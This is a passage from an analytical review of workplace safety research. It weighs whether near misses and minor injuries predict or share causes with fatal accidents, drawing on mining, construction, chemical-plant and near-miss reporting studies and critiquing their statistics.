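In *Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (2008), Manuele draws the opposite conclusion from American data, calling it a myth that preventing frequent incidents reduces severe ones equally. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of workers' compensation claims under $2,000 fell by 34%, while that of claims over $50,000 fell by only 7%. The number of injuries and illnesses that caused lost work time fell by 29% from 2000 to 2006, but the death rate fell only from 4.3 to 3.9 per 100,000 workers from 2001 to 2006.

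These are counts, so by Wright's argument they can't show that minor and serious events have different causes. They are evidence against the claim that deaths will fall in step with small injuries. That evidence is weaker because small claims are also the easiest to leave unfiled, and a drop in reporting would produce the same pattern.

Manuele's evidence about causes comes from his review of more than 1,200 investigation reports. He found that a large share of serious injuries and deaths happened during unusual or non-production work, when normal operations had broken down, or near sources of high energy. In some companies, 35% of serious injuries and deaths began with a departure from normal operations, and about half of major accidents involved powered mobile equipment such as forklifts and cranes. He concludes that the causes of rare, severe accidents don't appear in the data on frequent,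 minor ones.

But he gives no matching percentages for minor injuries. If 35% of those also followed a departure from normal operations, his figure would support the view that minor and serious events share causes. He also describes the reports as "abysmal" on average, because many investigators stopped once they had found a worker's error. That is a fair complaint about the firms, but it also makes the reports a poor basis for his own account of what caused the accidents.

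His argument is stronger as a claim that minor incidents may teach a firm about only some of its work. A factory that studies the cuts and strains of its production line may learn nothing about the risks to a crew that occasionally replaces an 800-pound motor on a platform 15 feet up. Manuele does accept that a minor incident in routine work may predict a severe one if a high-energy source was present, such as a moving vehicle or an electric current. His disagreement with the defenders of near-miss reporting is therefore partly about which near misses to study.

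### What hurts and what kills on building sites

*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) makes the comparison that Manuele's review lacked. The researchers worked with 17 safety experts from North American construction, who chose seven factors that might distinguish serious injuries. They collected 38 incidents: 13 deaths or serious injuries, 13 minor injuries that needed at most first aid, and 12 high-potential events in which nobody suffered serious harm. The researchers removed any mention of the outcome from each case, and the experts then voted on which factors were present.

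| Factor present | Serious injury or death | High-potential event | Minor injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing direct control | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan missing or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Poor hazard recognition | 92% | 92% | 54% |
| Growing used to a risk | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| Poor response to a change | 38% | 33% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar task | 31% | 25% | 8% |
| Missing resources | 23% | 17% | 23% |

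A direct control is a safeguard, such as a guardrail, that acts on the source of danger and works even if someone makes a mistake. Of the seven factors, only missing direct controls and problems with the work plan differed significantly between the serious and the minor injuries. None differed significantly between the serious injuries and the high-potential events.

The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers defined a high-potential event as one that exposed someone to more than 1,500 joules of energy without a direct control, so that column had to show 100% however the experts voted. (A 75-kilogram adult who falls two metres hits the ground with about that much energy.) The minor injuries all involved less than 500 joules. A worker who trips on level ground rarely needs a direct control, so experts would seldom call one missing, and the researchers counted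 a factor as absent whenever the experts thought it didn't apply. Much of the gap between 100% and 8% may therefore come from comparing different kinds of accident, such as falling off a roof and tripping over a cable.

The difference in work plans, 92% against 23%, is better evidence because it does not follow from the definitions. It still compares different hazards, though, and a crew is more likely to need a written plan to lift a steel beam than to carry a bucket.

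The researchers call the match between serious injuries and high-potential events "strong empirical evidence" that firms can learn from near misses, but 25 cases are too few to support that claim. For the work plan, the confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.25 to 227, so the odds of a faulty plan could be a quarter as high in serious injuries as in high-potential events, or more than 200 times as high. The sample is too small to reveal most differences that would matter.

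### Comparing events within one hazard class

Both sides could be right if near misses share causes with serious accidents of the same kind but with few other serious accidents. The safety researcher Andrew Hale suggested this in 2000. According to Wright, Hale had found that nearly all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened away from the chemical process, for instance when people walked around the site or used the stairs. We shouldn't expect to learn how a reactor might explode by studying twisted ankles. Hale proposed replacing the single triangle with a separate one for each type of event, so that a small leak would sit below a large leak and a stumble below a fatal fall.

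Alamgir, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Near miss and minor occupational injury*, found a similar pattern among health-care workers in three health regions. Across all kinds of incident combined, the proportions of different causes differed significantly between near misses, minor injuries and major injuries. Among musculoskeletal injuries alone, such as strained backs, minor and major cases had similar causes and happened during similar activities. The most common causes were also the same at every level of severity. The researchers conclude that safety programmes could use near misses and minor injuries to measure their results.

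That conclusion is too broad. The similar proportions were for minor and major musculoskeletal injuries. Near misses of that kind are hard to identify, because a nurse who lifts a patient awkwardly and feels no pain has nothing to report. Back strains are also rarely fatal. And two groups can have the same most common cause even if it accounts for quite different shares of each.

The largest body of evidence comes from the Netherlands. The *StoryBuilder User Manual* (2012), from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, describes a database of about 23,000 accidents that the country's labour inspectorate had investigated, divided among 36 hazards. According to OSHwiki, these hazards include "struck by moving vehicle", and the developers started from a detailed analysis of around 9,000 investigations. For each hazard they drew a bow-tie, a diagram with the routes to a loss of control on one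 side, the routes from there to injury on the other, and safeguards along the way. Analysts enter each accident as a path through the diagram, which shows what failed and why.

In a 2015 study that used these data, the safety researcher Linda Bellamy compared fatal accidents with serious non-fatal ones from the same hazard. According to *The Things That Hurt People*, every cause she identified in the fatal accidents also appeared in the non-fatal ones, but in different proportions. Among accidents involving explosions, for instance, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal cases and 13% of the non-fatal ones.

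A plant that studied only non-fatal explosions would therefore have learned that ventilation can fail, but would have underestimated its role in fatal ones. Preventing every explosion in which ventilation failed would have removed 13% of the non-fatal accidents and 36% of the fatal ones. Another measure could remove the same share of non-fatal accidents but prevent almost no deaths, if it acted on a cause that rarely features in fatal accidents. So even within one hazard class, the reduction in non-fatal accidents doesn't determine the reduction in deaths.

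Bellamy's result explains much of the disagreement. Researchers who pool accidents on stairs with accidents at reactors, or trips with falls from a roof, will find different causes for minor and serious events because they are comparing different hazards. Wright also pooled incidents, but most of hers involved the same people doing the same job, which may be why her profiles look so similar. Manuele's exception for high-energy events is consistent with Bellamy's result, since a near miss with a moving forklift belongs to the same hazard class as a death caused by one.

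This evidence can't settle the matter for near misses, because the database contained hardly any. RIVM (2012) describes it as a set of serious accidents reported by employers and investigated by the inspectorate. Bellamy (2018) lists more than 30,000 occupational accidents in a later version but only 59 near misses, all from one company and all involving major hazards such as chemical leaks. Bellamy's comparison therefore covers only the top of the triangle. An accident that put someone in hospital has already got past most of the safeguards, so it is probably more like a fatal accident than like a typical near miss.

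The claim could also become true by definition. Wright pointed out that Hale never explained what counts as a similar type of event. If researchers can keep dividing a hazard class until the causes match, they will always find a match. To avoid this, they would have to fix the classes before looking at the causes, as the Dutch team did with its 36 hazards.

### How far back to trace a cause

Suppose a yard has had 100 near misses and ten serious accidents with falling loads. Unlatched hooks caused 80% of the near misses and 20% of the accidents, and worn slings caused the rest. An investigator who records only the equipment fault will report that the near misses and accidents had very different causes. Another investigator asks why nobody had noticed these faults, and finds that the supervisor had skipped the morning inspection every time. She codes all 110 events as poor supervision, so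 she reports the same cause for both groups.

Both investigators have described the yard correctly, but which description is useful depends on what the manager plans to do. Self-closing latches would prevent most of the near misses but few of the serious accidents, so the equipment-level profiles correctly predict their effect. Bringing back the morning inspection might prevent both equally, in which case the supervision-level profiles correctly predict its effect. A comparison of causes is relevant to the reduction claim only if it uses the level at which the proposed measure would act.

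Broad categories can also produce a match that means little. "Human error" fits nearly any accident, so a scheme that contains little else will make all profiles look alike. "Poor supervision" may cover both a supervisor who skipped an inspection and one who let people walk under a load, although the two need different remedies. At the other extreme, if investigators record every detail, no two events will have the same causes. Manuele leans in this direction when he calls many serious accidents "unique and singular". Wright found no significant differences among her four broad groups and three among the 21 specific causes. This is what one would expect if broader labels hide differences, but testing more causes also gave her more chances to find one.

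Firms often set the level of analysis without meaning to. In *Can We Use Near-Miss Reports for Accident Prevention?*, Rasmussen, Drupsteen and Dyreborg (2013) studied 550 near-miss reports from the three companies operating in the Danish North Sea. The companies closed cases they rated as low-risk without further analysis, and looked for deeper causes only when the potential harm seemed greater. The most common response to a gas leak was to repair it, as happened in 76 of 98 leaks. In eight cases someone checked whether the same fault existed elsewhere, and in six the company updated its procedures.

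Anyone who compared these files with the inquiry into a major explosion would attribute the small leaks to broken parts and the explosion to bad management, even if bad management had caused them all. The companies could miss such causes. On the Danish platforms, for example, knives kept turning up in the laundry, even though staff discussed the problem at a safety meeting each time.

The reports were also a biased sample of all near misses. Most employees mainly reported equipment problems, and the researchers think fear of blame kept many events involving people's behaviour out of the system. If so, near-miss files overstate the share of technical causes. This could explain part of the difference in Wright's railway data, where technical causes made up 14% of near-miss codes and 5% of injury-accident codes.

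### Sorting reports by what could have happened

Near-miss reports also vary widely in how much danger they describe. Of the 98 Danish gas leaks, the companies put 70 in the lowest risk category and two in the highest. About six in ten reports about people's behaviour were at the lowest of five levels, and three reports were at the highest. A hypothetical quarry might have 100 near-miss reports, 20 of them about events that could hardly have hurt anyone and 25 about events that could have killed someone.

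A profile of all 100 reports would mix the causes of both kinds, so a manager who wants to prevent deaths has more reason to study the 25. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* describes a common way to select such reports by rating each near miss for severity and likelihood, then investigating the riskiest further.

Some evidence suggests that high-potential near misses resemble serious accidents more closely than other near misses do. In a study described in Wright's review, Kaplan, Battles and Mercer examined 371 blood transfusion errors. They graded near misses by the harm that could have followed and compared them with events that reached a patient. The causes of the two groups didn't differ significantly where the actual or potential harm was serious, or where it was minor, but they did among events with no ill effects. As in the construction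 study, the evidence for a match is weaker than it sounds. The researchers called a difference significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in 1,000, so they could easily have overlooked a real one.

It is hard to sort incidents by how serious they could have been. CIRAS asked drivers to rate what might have happened, and they rated a third of the reported incidents as potentially fatal. Wright suspects that some drivers gave high ratings so that the company would take them seriously, and that others imagined every possible failure happening at once. When the administrators rated the incidents themselves, their scores were unreliable. One of the Danish companies rated its near misses in two databases, and the ratings sometimes disagreed. The 1,500-joule rule from the construction study depends less on opinion, but it is harder to apply to a tank without oxygen than to a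 falling beam.

Sorting by potential harm can also discard useful information about causes. Wright gives the example of two drivers who pass a red signal for the same reason. One does it where the track layout keeps other trains out of the way, so the company records no potential for harm. The other does it where his train could collide with another. Only the second event belongs in a count of high-potential near misses, but an investigator who wants to know why drivers miss signals can learn as much from the first.

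## Whether workplaces with more near misses have more deaths

If near misses and deaths share causes, workplaces with more near misses should tend to have more deaths. Researchers can check this by counting events, without judging what caused each one. But they need a great many workplaces, because most have no deaths in any given year. American mines offer the best data, because they must report some events that hurt nobody, and each mine has a permanent code that lets researchers follow it for years.

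### From one year to the next at American mines

Yorio and Moore linked each mine's incidents in one year to deaths there in the next. Their data covered 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. They found 668 fatal years, meaning years in which a mine had at least one death. The average mine operated for about eight of the thirteen years, so its chance of a fatal year was roughly 1 in 300 in any given year.

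These data cover only the near misses that mines must report. They include roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, floods, fires that burned for more than 30 minutes, and cases in which workers were trapped for at least half an hour. About three-quarters of the 22,140 near misses were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. Mines don't have to report everyday close calls, such as a driver braking just short of a colleague.

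Yorio and Moore report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a mine with a 1 in 300 chance of a fatal year has odds of 1 to 299. An odds ratio of 1.08 per near miss means that each extra near miss in one year goes with odds 1.08 times as high in the next. For events this rare, the odds and the chance are almost equal, so the chance is also about 8% higher, or about 1 in 278 instead of 1 in 300. The ratios multiply, so ten extra near misses go with odds about 2.2 times as high.

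| Event in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other three kinds of event. A mine with 1,000 workers will usually have more near misses and more deaths than a gravel pit with five, because people work more hours there. The adjusted model in effect compares mines with similar hours and similar numbers of injuries. The odds ratio per near miss then drops to 1.02 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.03), and ten extra near misses go with odds 22% higher instead of more than twice as high.

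Most of the original association therefore came from the size of the mine and its other incidents. Ten times as many hours worked was associated with about six times the odds of a death, the same increase as about 90 extra near misses. But the controls may remove too much, because if bad management causes both roof falls and injuries, holding injuries constant removes part of the link between bad management and deaths. The true odds ratio per near miss could lie between 1.02 and 1.08.

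Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, a figure that resembles one of Heinrich's ratios. They seem to have divided 6.63, the odds ratio for a disabling injury, by 0.08, the increase in odds for each near miss. But odds ratios multiply, so about 25 near misses, each with an odds ratio of 1.08, have the same effect as one disabling injury. With the controls, the figure is about 16.

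Yorio and Moore also tested for the shape of the triangle, in which milder events should matter less. Injuries that led to lost working days mattered slightly less than injuries that didn't, the opposite of the expected pattern. The expected pattern did appear when they grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted. After adjusting for hours, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a fatal year compared with mines that had none. Mines with 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and mines with fewer days had no higher odds. However, they chose these cut-offs after trying several and seeing where the odds changed, which made it easier to find a series of steps. They conclude that no fixed ratio exists, so their data are evidence against the ratio claim even within a single industry.

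### Why roof falls might go with deaths

Mines that work the same hours can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Nearly half of the mines in the study were sand and gravel mines, which are almost always open pits with no roof to fall. Underground coal miners face roof falls as well as gas, explosive dust and heavy machines in narrow tunnels. The number of roof falls therefore partly reflects whether a mine is underground. Yorio and Moore did not control for the type of mine, so some or all of the remaining 2% per near miss could reflect the difference between underground and open-pit mines.

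The rates they report fit this suspicion. Mines had 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours (about a year's work for 100 people) in the year before a fatal year and 0.18 in other years, a nearly sevenfold difference. Injuries that led to lost working days were only about twice as frequent before a fatal year. We would expect this if near-miss rates mainly reflect whether a mine is underground or an open pit, but also if a roof fall is a better warning of death than a sprained wrist. We can't tell from these averages which explanation is right.

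*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) presents the same data and results to the mining industry, so it isn't an independent test. But it adds a breakdown of what caused the events at each level of severity.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | under 0.3% |
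| Slips and falls | 10% | 25% | under 0.3% |
| Roof falls | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling materials | under 1.4% | 34% | under 0.3% |
| Hoisting | under 1.4% | under 0.8% | 14% |

Haulage and machinery caused nearly half of the deaths but less than 1% of the reported near misses. Trucks surely come close to hitting people far more often than the reports show, but mines aren't legally required to report it. On these figures, preventing every roof fall would have removed 73% of the industry's reported near misses but only 9% of its deaths, or about 68 deaths over the thirteen years.

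A better test would look at one type of hazard at a time, for example by checking whether mines with more roof falls go on to have more deaths from roof falls. Moore and colleagues did not split the data by cause because there were too few deaths in each group.

### More reports after a death

Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, ran a similar analysis on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. They counted 413 fatal years, meaning years in which a mine had at least one death. After adjusting for hours worked, each extra near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal year. Seven of the twelve years overlap with the earlier study, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The analysis also did not control for the type of mine, as in the earlier study.

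The results for injuries were less consistent. Permanently disabling injuries no longer predicted deaths, while the two milder kinds now did, at 2% and 4% per injury. This may be partly because the 2020 models each included only one kind of event, while the controlled 2018 model included all of them. Near misses were the only kind of event that significantly predicted deaths in both studies after the researchers controlled for hours.

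Yorio and colleagues also found that mines with a death in one year reported 67% more near misses than other mines the next year, after adjusting for hours worked, but did not have significantly more injuries. The researchers think that a death makes miners and managers more alert and so more likely to report near misses. If they are right, the extra reports would reflect greater attention rather than greater danger, and these mines had previously failed to report events as the law required.

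Extra reporting of this kind could also explain part of the link between near misses and later deaths. In the earlier data, 69 mines had two or more fatal years. Suppose a dangerous mine has a death, its crews start to report more, and two years later someone else dies there. The extra reports come before the second death and appear to predict it, even if the number of roof falls never changed.

But the 67% may reflect differences between mines rather than an increase after a death. Yorio and colleagues compared mines that had just had a death with other mines, not with their own earlier records. An underground mine has more roof falls than a gravel pit every year, so it would show more near misses after a death even if its reporting hadn't changed. In the earlier study, mines that had a death already had far more near misses than other mines the year before. To find out whether deaths lead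 to more reporting, researchers would have to compare each mine's reports before and after its fatal year.

### Injury rates and major accidents at chemical plants

Chemical plants provide a different test because everyday injuries there may have little to do with the chemical process, as Hale found at a Dutch plant. In _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) matched government records of work injuries and illnesses with those of accidents involving dangerous chemicals at 1,086 American sites between 1996 and 2000. Neither set of records included near misses, so the comparison concerns the upper part of the triangle.

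Sites that had major chemical accidents had lower rates of worker injury and illness than other sites. At the 53 sites where a chemical accident had killed someone, forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors, harmed the environment or done at least $100,000 of damage, workers had 2.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees a year, compared with 3.5 at the other sites.

Elliott and colleagues had a better explanation, which was that the data mixed different industries. Poultry processors have many injuries but keep relatively small amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries but keep large amounts of explosive material. An invented example shows how mixing such industries can reverse an association.

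| | Sites | Chance of a major accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry plants with many injuries | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Poultry plants with few injuries | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Refineries with many injuries | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Refineries with few injuries | 80 | 10% | 8.0 |

Among the poultry plants, sites with high injury rates have twice the risk of a major accident, and the same is true among the refineries. But if we pool all 200 sites, the 100 with high injury rates have 5.6 expected major accidents and the 100 with low injury rates have 8.2. This is because most of the sites with low injury rates are refineries, which have a higher risk of major accidents than poultry plants.

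To correct for this, the researchers gave each site a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times the amount that required registration would have to double to reach the site's stock, then added up the counts. A site with four times the registration amount of ammonia (two doublings) and twice the registration amount of chlorine (one doubling) would score 3. Among sites with similar scores, the negative association disappeared, but there was no significant positive association either. Sites with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year, about three times the average, seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that injured someone, but chance could easily explain the difference. The results were much the same for food processors alone and for chemical manufacturers alone.

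They call this weak evidence that everyday safety prevents major accidents, which is fair. With only 53 sites in the more serious group, they could have missed a moderate link. The hazard score also leaves out the temperature and pressure at which a plant uses its chemicals, so it only partly corrects for how dangerous the sites are. Only about three of the sites had a fatal accident. Still, the findings don't support treating a low injury rate as proof that a process is safe, as BP managers did before the company's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005.

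After controlling for hours and other events, Yorio and Moore found that ordinary injuries in mines barely predicted later deaths, while near misses still predicted them slightly. Unlike a strained back, a roof fall that hits nobody involves a type of hazard that kills miners. This fits Bellamy's finding that minor accidents are informative about serious ones involving the same hazard.

### When fewer injuries go with more deaths

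Several researchers have found a negative association outside the chemical industry too. Wright had criticised the comparison of Finnish deaths with building activity in *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998). The paper also compared deaths with non-fatal accidents, using national figures from 1977 to 1991. Yorio and colleagues cite this second comparison as evidence that efforts to bring already low injury numbers in construction close to zero made deaths more likely. The study can't show this, because it didn't examine what firms did to prevent injuries.

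A recession could be a simpler explanation. When construction slows, firms change which jobs they do and which workers they keep, so the remaining work may be more or less dangerous per hour. Workers who fear losing their jobs may also leave minor injuries such as sprains unreported. Deaths are much harder to hide, so the recorded injury rate could fall while the death rate stayed the same or rose.

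Yorio and colleagues also describe a 2013 comparison by Mendeloff and Burns, which found that most American states had either a high death rate and a low rate of non-fatal injuries, or the reverse. For commercial aviation, Yorio and colleagues cite work by Dekker, Amalberti, and O'Leary and Chappell as showing that more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. Only the airline finding is mainly about events that hurt nobody, and it is based on reported incidents rather than the true number.

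Differences in reporting can reverse a positive association. Suppose workers in one state have five injuries per 100 workers a year and report 80% of them, while workers in another have six and report half. The official rates are 4 and 3, so the second state looks safer although it is more dangerous. If the second state also has more deaths, the published figures will show a negative association between injuries and deaths, although the true one is positive. The same thing would happen with airlines if pilots at well-run companies trusted their managers and reported more.

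We can test this explanation by looking at injuries that are hard to hide. Moore and colleagues think American mines are unlikely to under-report serious injuries by much, given the reporting rules and how the regulator enforces them. Permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths in the 2000–2012 data and had no significant link with them in the 2006–2017 data. The lack of a significantly negative association in mines makes it more plausible that incomplete reporting contributes to the negative associations elsewhere, although mines may differ from airlines and building sites in other ways.

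Differences in hazards can have the same effect without any under-reporting. A state with many loggers and oil workers will have more deaths, while one with many hospitals and warehouses will have more back strains. Researchers can test this by comparing states within a single trade, or by measuring the hazard, as Elliott and colleagues did. Their negative association then disappeared. Hazards may also explain why disabling injuries were an unreliable guide to deaths in mines. Nearly half of these injuries happened while people were handling materials, which caused hardly any deaths.

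Pressure to report few injuries may also make a workplace more dangerous. According to Yorio and colleagues, some researchers argue that it leads people to conceal risks, which then build up unnoticed. Even if this is true, the harm comes from suppressing reports. That would be a reason not to reward managers for low report counts, but it wouldn't show that preventing near misses is harmful.

Under-reporting can affect positive results too. If every mine reported half of its near misses, each report would represent two events, and the odds ratio of 1.02 per report would be about 1.01 per actual near miss. If the most dangerous mines reported the smallest share, the true link would be stronger than the published one. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without an independent count of roof falls.

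### Counting safeguards instead of events

Observers can avoid some of these problems by checking on site whether safeguards are in place. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues tried this with 31 utility and construction organisations in the United States and Canada. They trained safety staff at each organisation to watch crews over three months in 2024. The staff recorded every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, such as a suspended load, and whether a direct control protected the workers from it.

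An organisation's score was the percentage of these hazards that had a direct control. Scores for the 23 organisations listed in the study ranged from 17% to 92%, with an average of 54%. A crew working on an unguarded edge lowers the score even if nobody slips or files a report. In the formula for expected deaths, the score is mainly a guide to p, the chance that an event kills someone. For example, a guardrail keeps a worker who stumbles from falling, but it doesn't reduce the number of stumbles.

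The researchers then tracked injuries for four months. After adjusting for hours worked, each additional percentage point on the score was associated with 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths, which would be about 26% fewer over ten points. The confidence interval for the 3% is wide, from almost nothing to about 6%, because there were few injuries to study. The 31 organisations had a total of 106 serious injuries and deaths in the 22 months for which they supplied records, an average of about 19 every four months.

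Other results in the same analysis are harder to explain. Organisations with better control scores had more injuries that led to restricted work or a transfer to another job. Organisations also had about 7% more serious injuries for each extra point on their score for safety briefings before work. Bayona and colleagues suggest that organisations with good briefings may report serious injuries more fully. If reporting differs that much between organisations, it could also have affected the encouraging result for direct controls.

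The margins of error are too narrow because the statistical model attributes any difference between organisations with the same score and the same hours to chance, although they do different work under different managers. For example, the researchers report a statistically significant association between better controls and fewer deaths, even though only four people died in the 22 months.

Another problem is that the model for serious injuries did not adjust for the type of organisation, although utilities scored about 22 points higher than contractors on average. If utilities have fewer serious injuries for other reasons, such as more routine work, the difference would be wrongly attributed to their guardrails. Organisations with fewer past injuries also had better scores, so good controls could be a result of whatever had already made them safe. The researchers say that their findings are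 correlational and that they don't know which factor influences the other.

So the study is promising but doesn't establish that the score predicts deaths, let alone that raising it prevents them. Unlike in the mining studies, though, there is a clear physical reason to expect a benefit. Putting a guardrail on a roof edge makes people less likely to fall off, whereas reducing the number of reported near misses has no such direct effect.

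### Predicting deaths and preventing them

The odds ratio of 1.02 can help a mine inspector choose which mines to visit, regardless of why near misses and deaths go together. If underground mines have more of both, choosing mines with many roof falls will lead her to underground mines, which is where she should go. But the ratio can mislead a mine manager who wants to know what will happen to his miners if he reduces the number of roof falls, because the association may come from the type of mine.

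The number of near misses is a weak guide even for the inspector. Suppose 1,000 mines each have a 1 in 300 chance of a fatal year, so about three would be expected to have one. If each mine had 20 more near misses but the same hours worked and the same injuries, the expected number of mines with a fatal year would be about five. If each instead had ten times the hours, it would be about 19. An inspector who knew only each mine's size would already have most of the useful information.

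Yorio and Moore also think that if a mine has fewer minor events, "a decline of an unknown proportion should be expected" in deaths. Their study can't support this, because they never observed what happened when a mine set out to reduce its near misses. Two years later, Yorio and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their findings on prediction don't show that one kind of event causes another.

Moore and colleagues defend the stronger claim by appealing to culture. They suggest that efforts to reduce near misses should reduce deaths even when the two have different causes, because they improve workers' skills, awareness and motivation. There is some evidence that culture matters in this way. Yorio and colleagues describe a survey by Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet of 2,188 workers on 28 offshore installations. Installations where workers thought safety had a high priority had fewer incidents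 over the next twelve months. But incidents in the previous twelve months also predicted what workers thought, and the survey did not measure deaths.

The argument from culture also depends on how a mine reduces its near misses. Hiring more supervisors might prevent both roof falls and truck accidents, while longer roof bolts would prevent only the roof falls. The odds ratio comes from past differences between mines, so we can't use it to distinguish between these measures.

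The measured association can also understate the true link. Suppose a mine has ten roof falls in a year, the manager responds by replacing the bolts and closing the worst tunnels, and nobody dies the next year. In the data, this mine counts as evidence against a link between near misses and deaths, although the roof falls were a real warning and the manager saved lives by acting on it. Something like this happened on a large construction project that Lingard and colleagues followed for five years, where injury rates predicted later changes in how often managers held safety talks and audits.

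Comparing each mine with its own past would solve one of these problems. An underground mine stays underground from one year to the next, so its type could not explain why years with many roof falls come before years with deaths. But a mine that expands into bad rock, loses its best supervisor or lengthens its shifts could still have more roof falls and more deaths for reasons that roof bolts would not fix. Only an intervention study could show how the bolts affect deaths, and it would have to count deaths from trucks as well as from falling rock.

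## What happened when firms introduced near-miss reporting

Many firms have asked workers to report more near misses, investigated and repaired some of the hazards reported, and then counted their injuries. The studies discussed here therefore involve an intervention, which the mining data lacked. But they had no count of near misses independent of the reports, so they don't directly test whether reducing near misses reduces serious harm.

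Suppose 100 loads fall in a crane yard in a year and the crews report ten of them. Under a new reporting programme, the crews report most drops and the manager replaces the worn slings they describe. The next year 60 loads fall and the crews report 45. Reports have more than quadrupled, although near misses have fallen by 40%. If injuries also fall, the yard's records will show more near misses and fewer injuries. This would look like evidence against the claim that reducing near misses reduces serious harm, even though near misses and injuries both fell.

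The records would look the same if the new slings had made no difference and the crews had become more careful, or if injuries had already been falling for years.

### Eight years at one American plant

*Near-miss reporting system as an occupational injury preventive intervention in manufacturing* (Lander, Eisen and colleagues, 2011) studied a mid-size electrical manufacturing plant that set up a database of near misses and injuries. Between 1999 and 2006, the plant recorded 261 near misses, 1,205 minor injuries and 205 recordable injuries. The rate of recordable injuries fell by an average of 16% a year, which compounds to a fall of about 70% over the period.

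The statistical model behind this figure includes time but not reporting, so it would produce the same estimate if newer machines or a more experienced workforce had reduced the injuries. The researchers did not compare the plant with a similar one that had no reporting system, so the best available substitute is the national trend. Manuele's figures for American lost-time injuries and illnesses imply a fall of about 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2006. The confidence interval for the plant's annual fall runs from 3% to 27%, so the plant may have improved no faster than the country. The comparison is rough because many recordable injuries cause no lost work time.

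Regression to the mean can also mislead before-and-after studies. The plant averaged about 26 recordable injuries a year. Even if the danger never changed, chance alone would produce 33 or more in roughly one year in ten. A manager is likely to start a safety programme after such a year, and the next year will on average have 26 injuries again, a fall of about 22% even if the programme had no effect. Regression to the mean can't explain a steady decline over eight years, but a bad first year would make the decline look steeper than it was.

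The plant logged about 33 near misses a year and 151 minor injuries, whereas in Heinrich's triangle near misses outnumber minor injuries. Unless mishaps at the plant nearly always hurt someone, most near misses went unreported. The 33 reports could still have led to some valuable repairs, but the published summary doesn't link any particular repair to a later fall in injuries.

### Thirty weeks on a construction site

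Reporting rose much more on a petrochemical construction project with about 3,000 workers. Mckay's thesis, *Measures of Effect*, compared the 15 weeks before a new near-miss programme with its first 15 weeks. The site asked each worker for three to five reports a year. Reports rose from 105 to 1,077, an increase of 926%, although Mckay gives it as 966%.

Recordable injuries occurred in eight of the 15 weeks before the programme and in one of the 15 weeks after it began. The weekly rates imply nine injuries before and one after. If the underlying danger had stayed the same, a split this uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. First-aid cases, which were far more common, didn't change significantly.

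Mckay describes how the programme was meant to work. A worker sees someone using a grinder without a face shield and reports it. Staff analyse the report and share it with the whole site the next day, reminding everyone that grinding requires a face shield and telling them where to get one. The aim is to prevent an injury from flying metal.

Many of these reports describe unsafe conditions rather than near misses in the usual sense. A face shield, for example, may be missing for hours without anyone coming close to injury. Reports about protective equipment rose from nine to 298, and reports about barricades from two to 111. Together these made up 38% of all reports during the programme. Reports of falling or flying objects, which are much closer to classic near misses, rose from 22 to 123. Mckay argues that the site is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in a few weeks, so the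 increase must reflect greater willingness to report. That is convincing, but it also means nobody knows whether the true number of near misses rose or fell.

He also reports a negative correlation between reports and recordable injuries over the 30 weeks, but this adds little to the before-and-after comparison. The early weeks had few reports and more injuries, and the later weeks had many reports and almost no injuries, so anything else that reduced injuries halfway through would have produced the same correlation. The correlation doesn't appear within the first 15 weeks, when the seven weeks with the highest reporting rates had five of the nine injuries and the other eight weeks had four.

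Several other things could explain the drop in injuries. Work on a construction site changes from month to month, so the later weeks may have involved safer jobs. If a run of injuries prompted the programme, some improvement would have followed anyway. The firm may also have classified injuries differently. Whether an injury counts as recordable depends partly on who treats it. If the site's medical staff had begun to handle eight borderline cases as first aid, recordable injuries would have almost disappeared, and the eight extra first-aid cases would have been hard to notice among dozens of others.

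Two other projects run by the same company served as controls. Mckay tested whether the three projects had the same typical rate of recordable injuries and found that they did not. He takes this as a sign that no company-wide change caused the improvement, but three sites can have different injury rates while all of them are getting safer. A more useful test would compare the change in injury rate at the site with the programme to the change at the other two over the same weeks.

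The evidence is good enough to justify a proper trial, but one site and ten injuries are too few to support his conclusion that the programme effectively reduces injuries.

### When attention rises and falls

Jones and colleagues (1999) studied near-miss reporting at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian industrial company. In a passage quoted in *Near Miss and Interventions* (Cooling, 2017), they say that accidents fell when the organisation focused more on near misses and rose again when it "relaxed on near misses". This is better evidence than a fall alone, because a long downward trend or regression to the mean after a bad year could explain the fall, but neither would explain a rise when reporting slackened.

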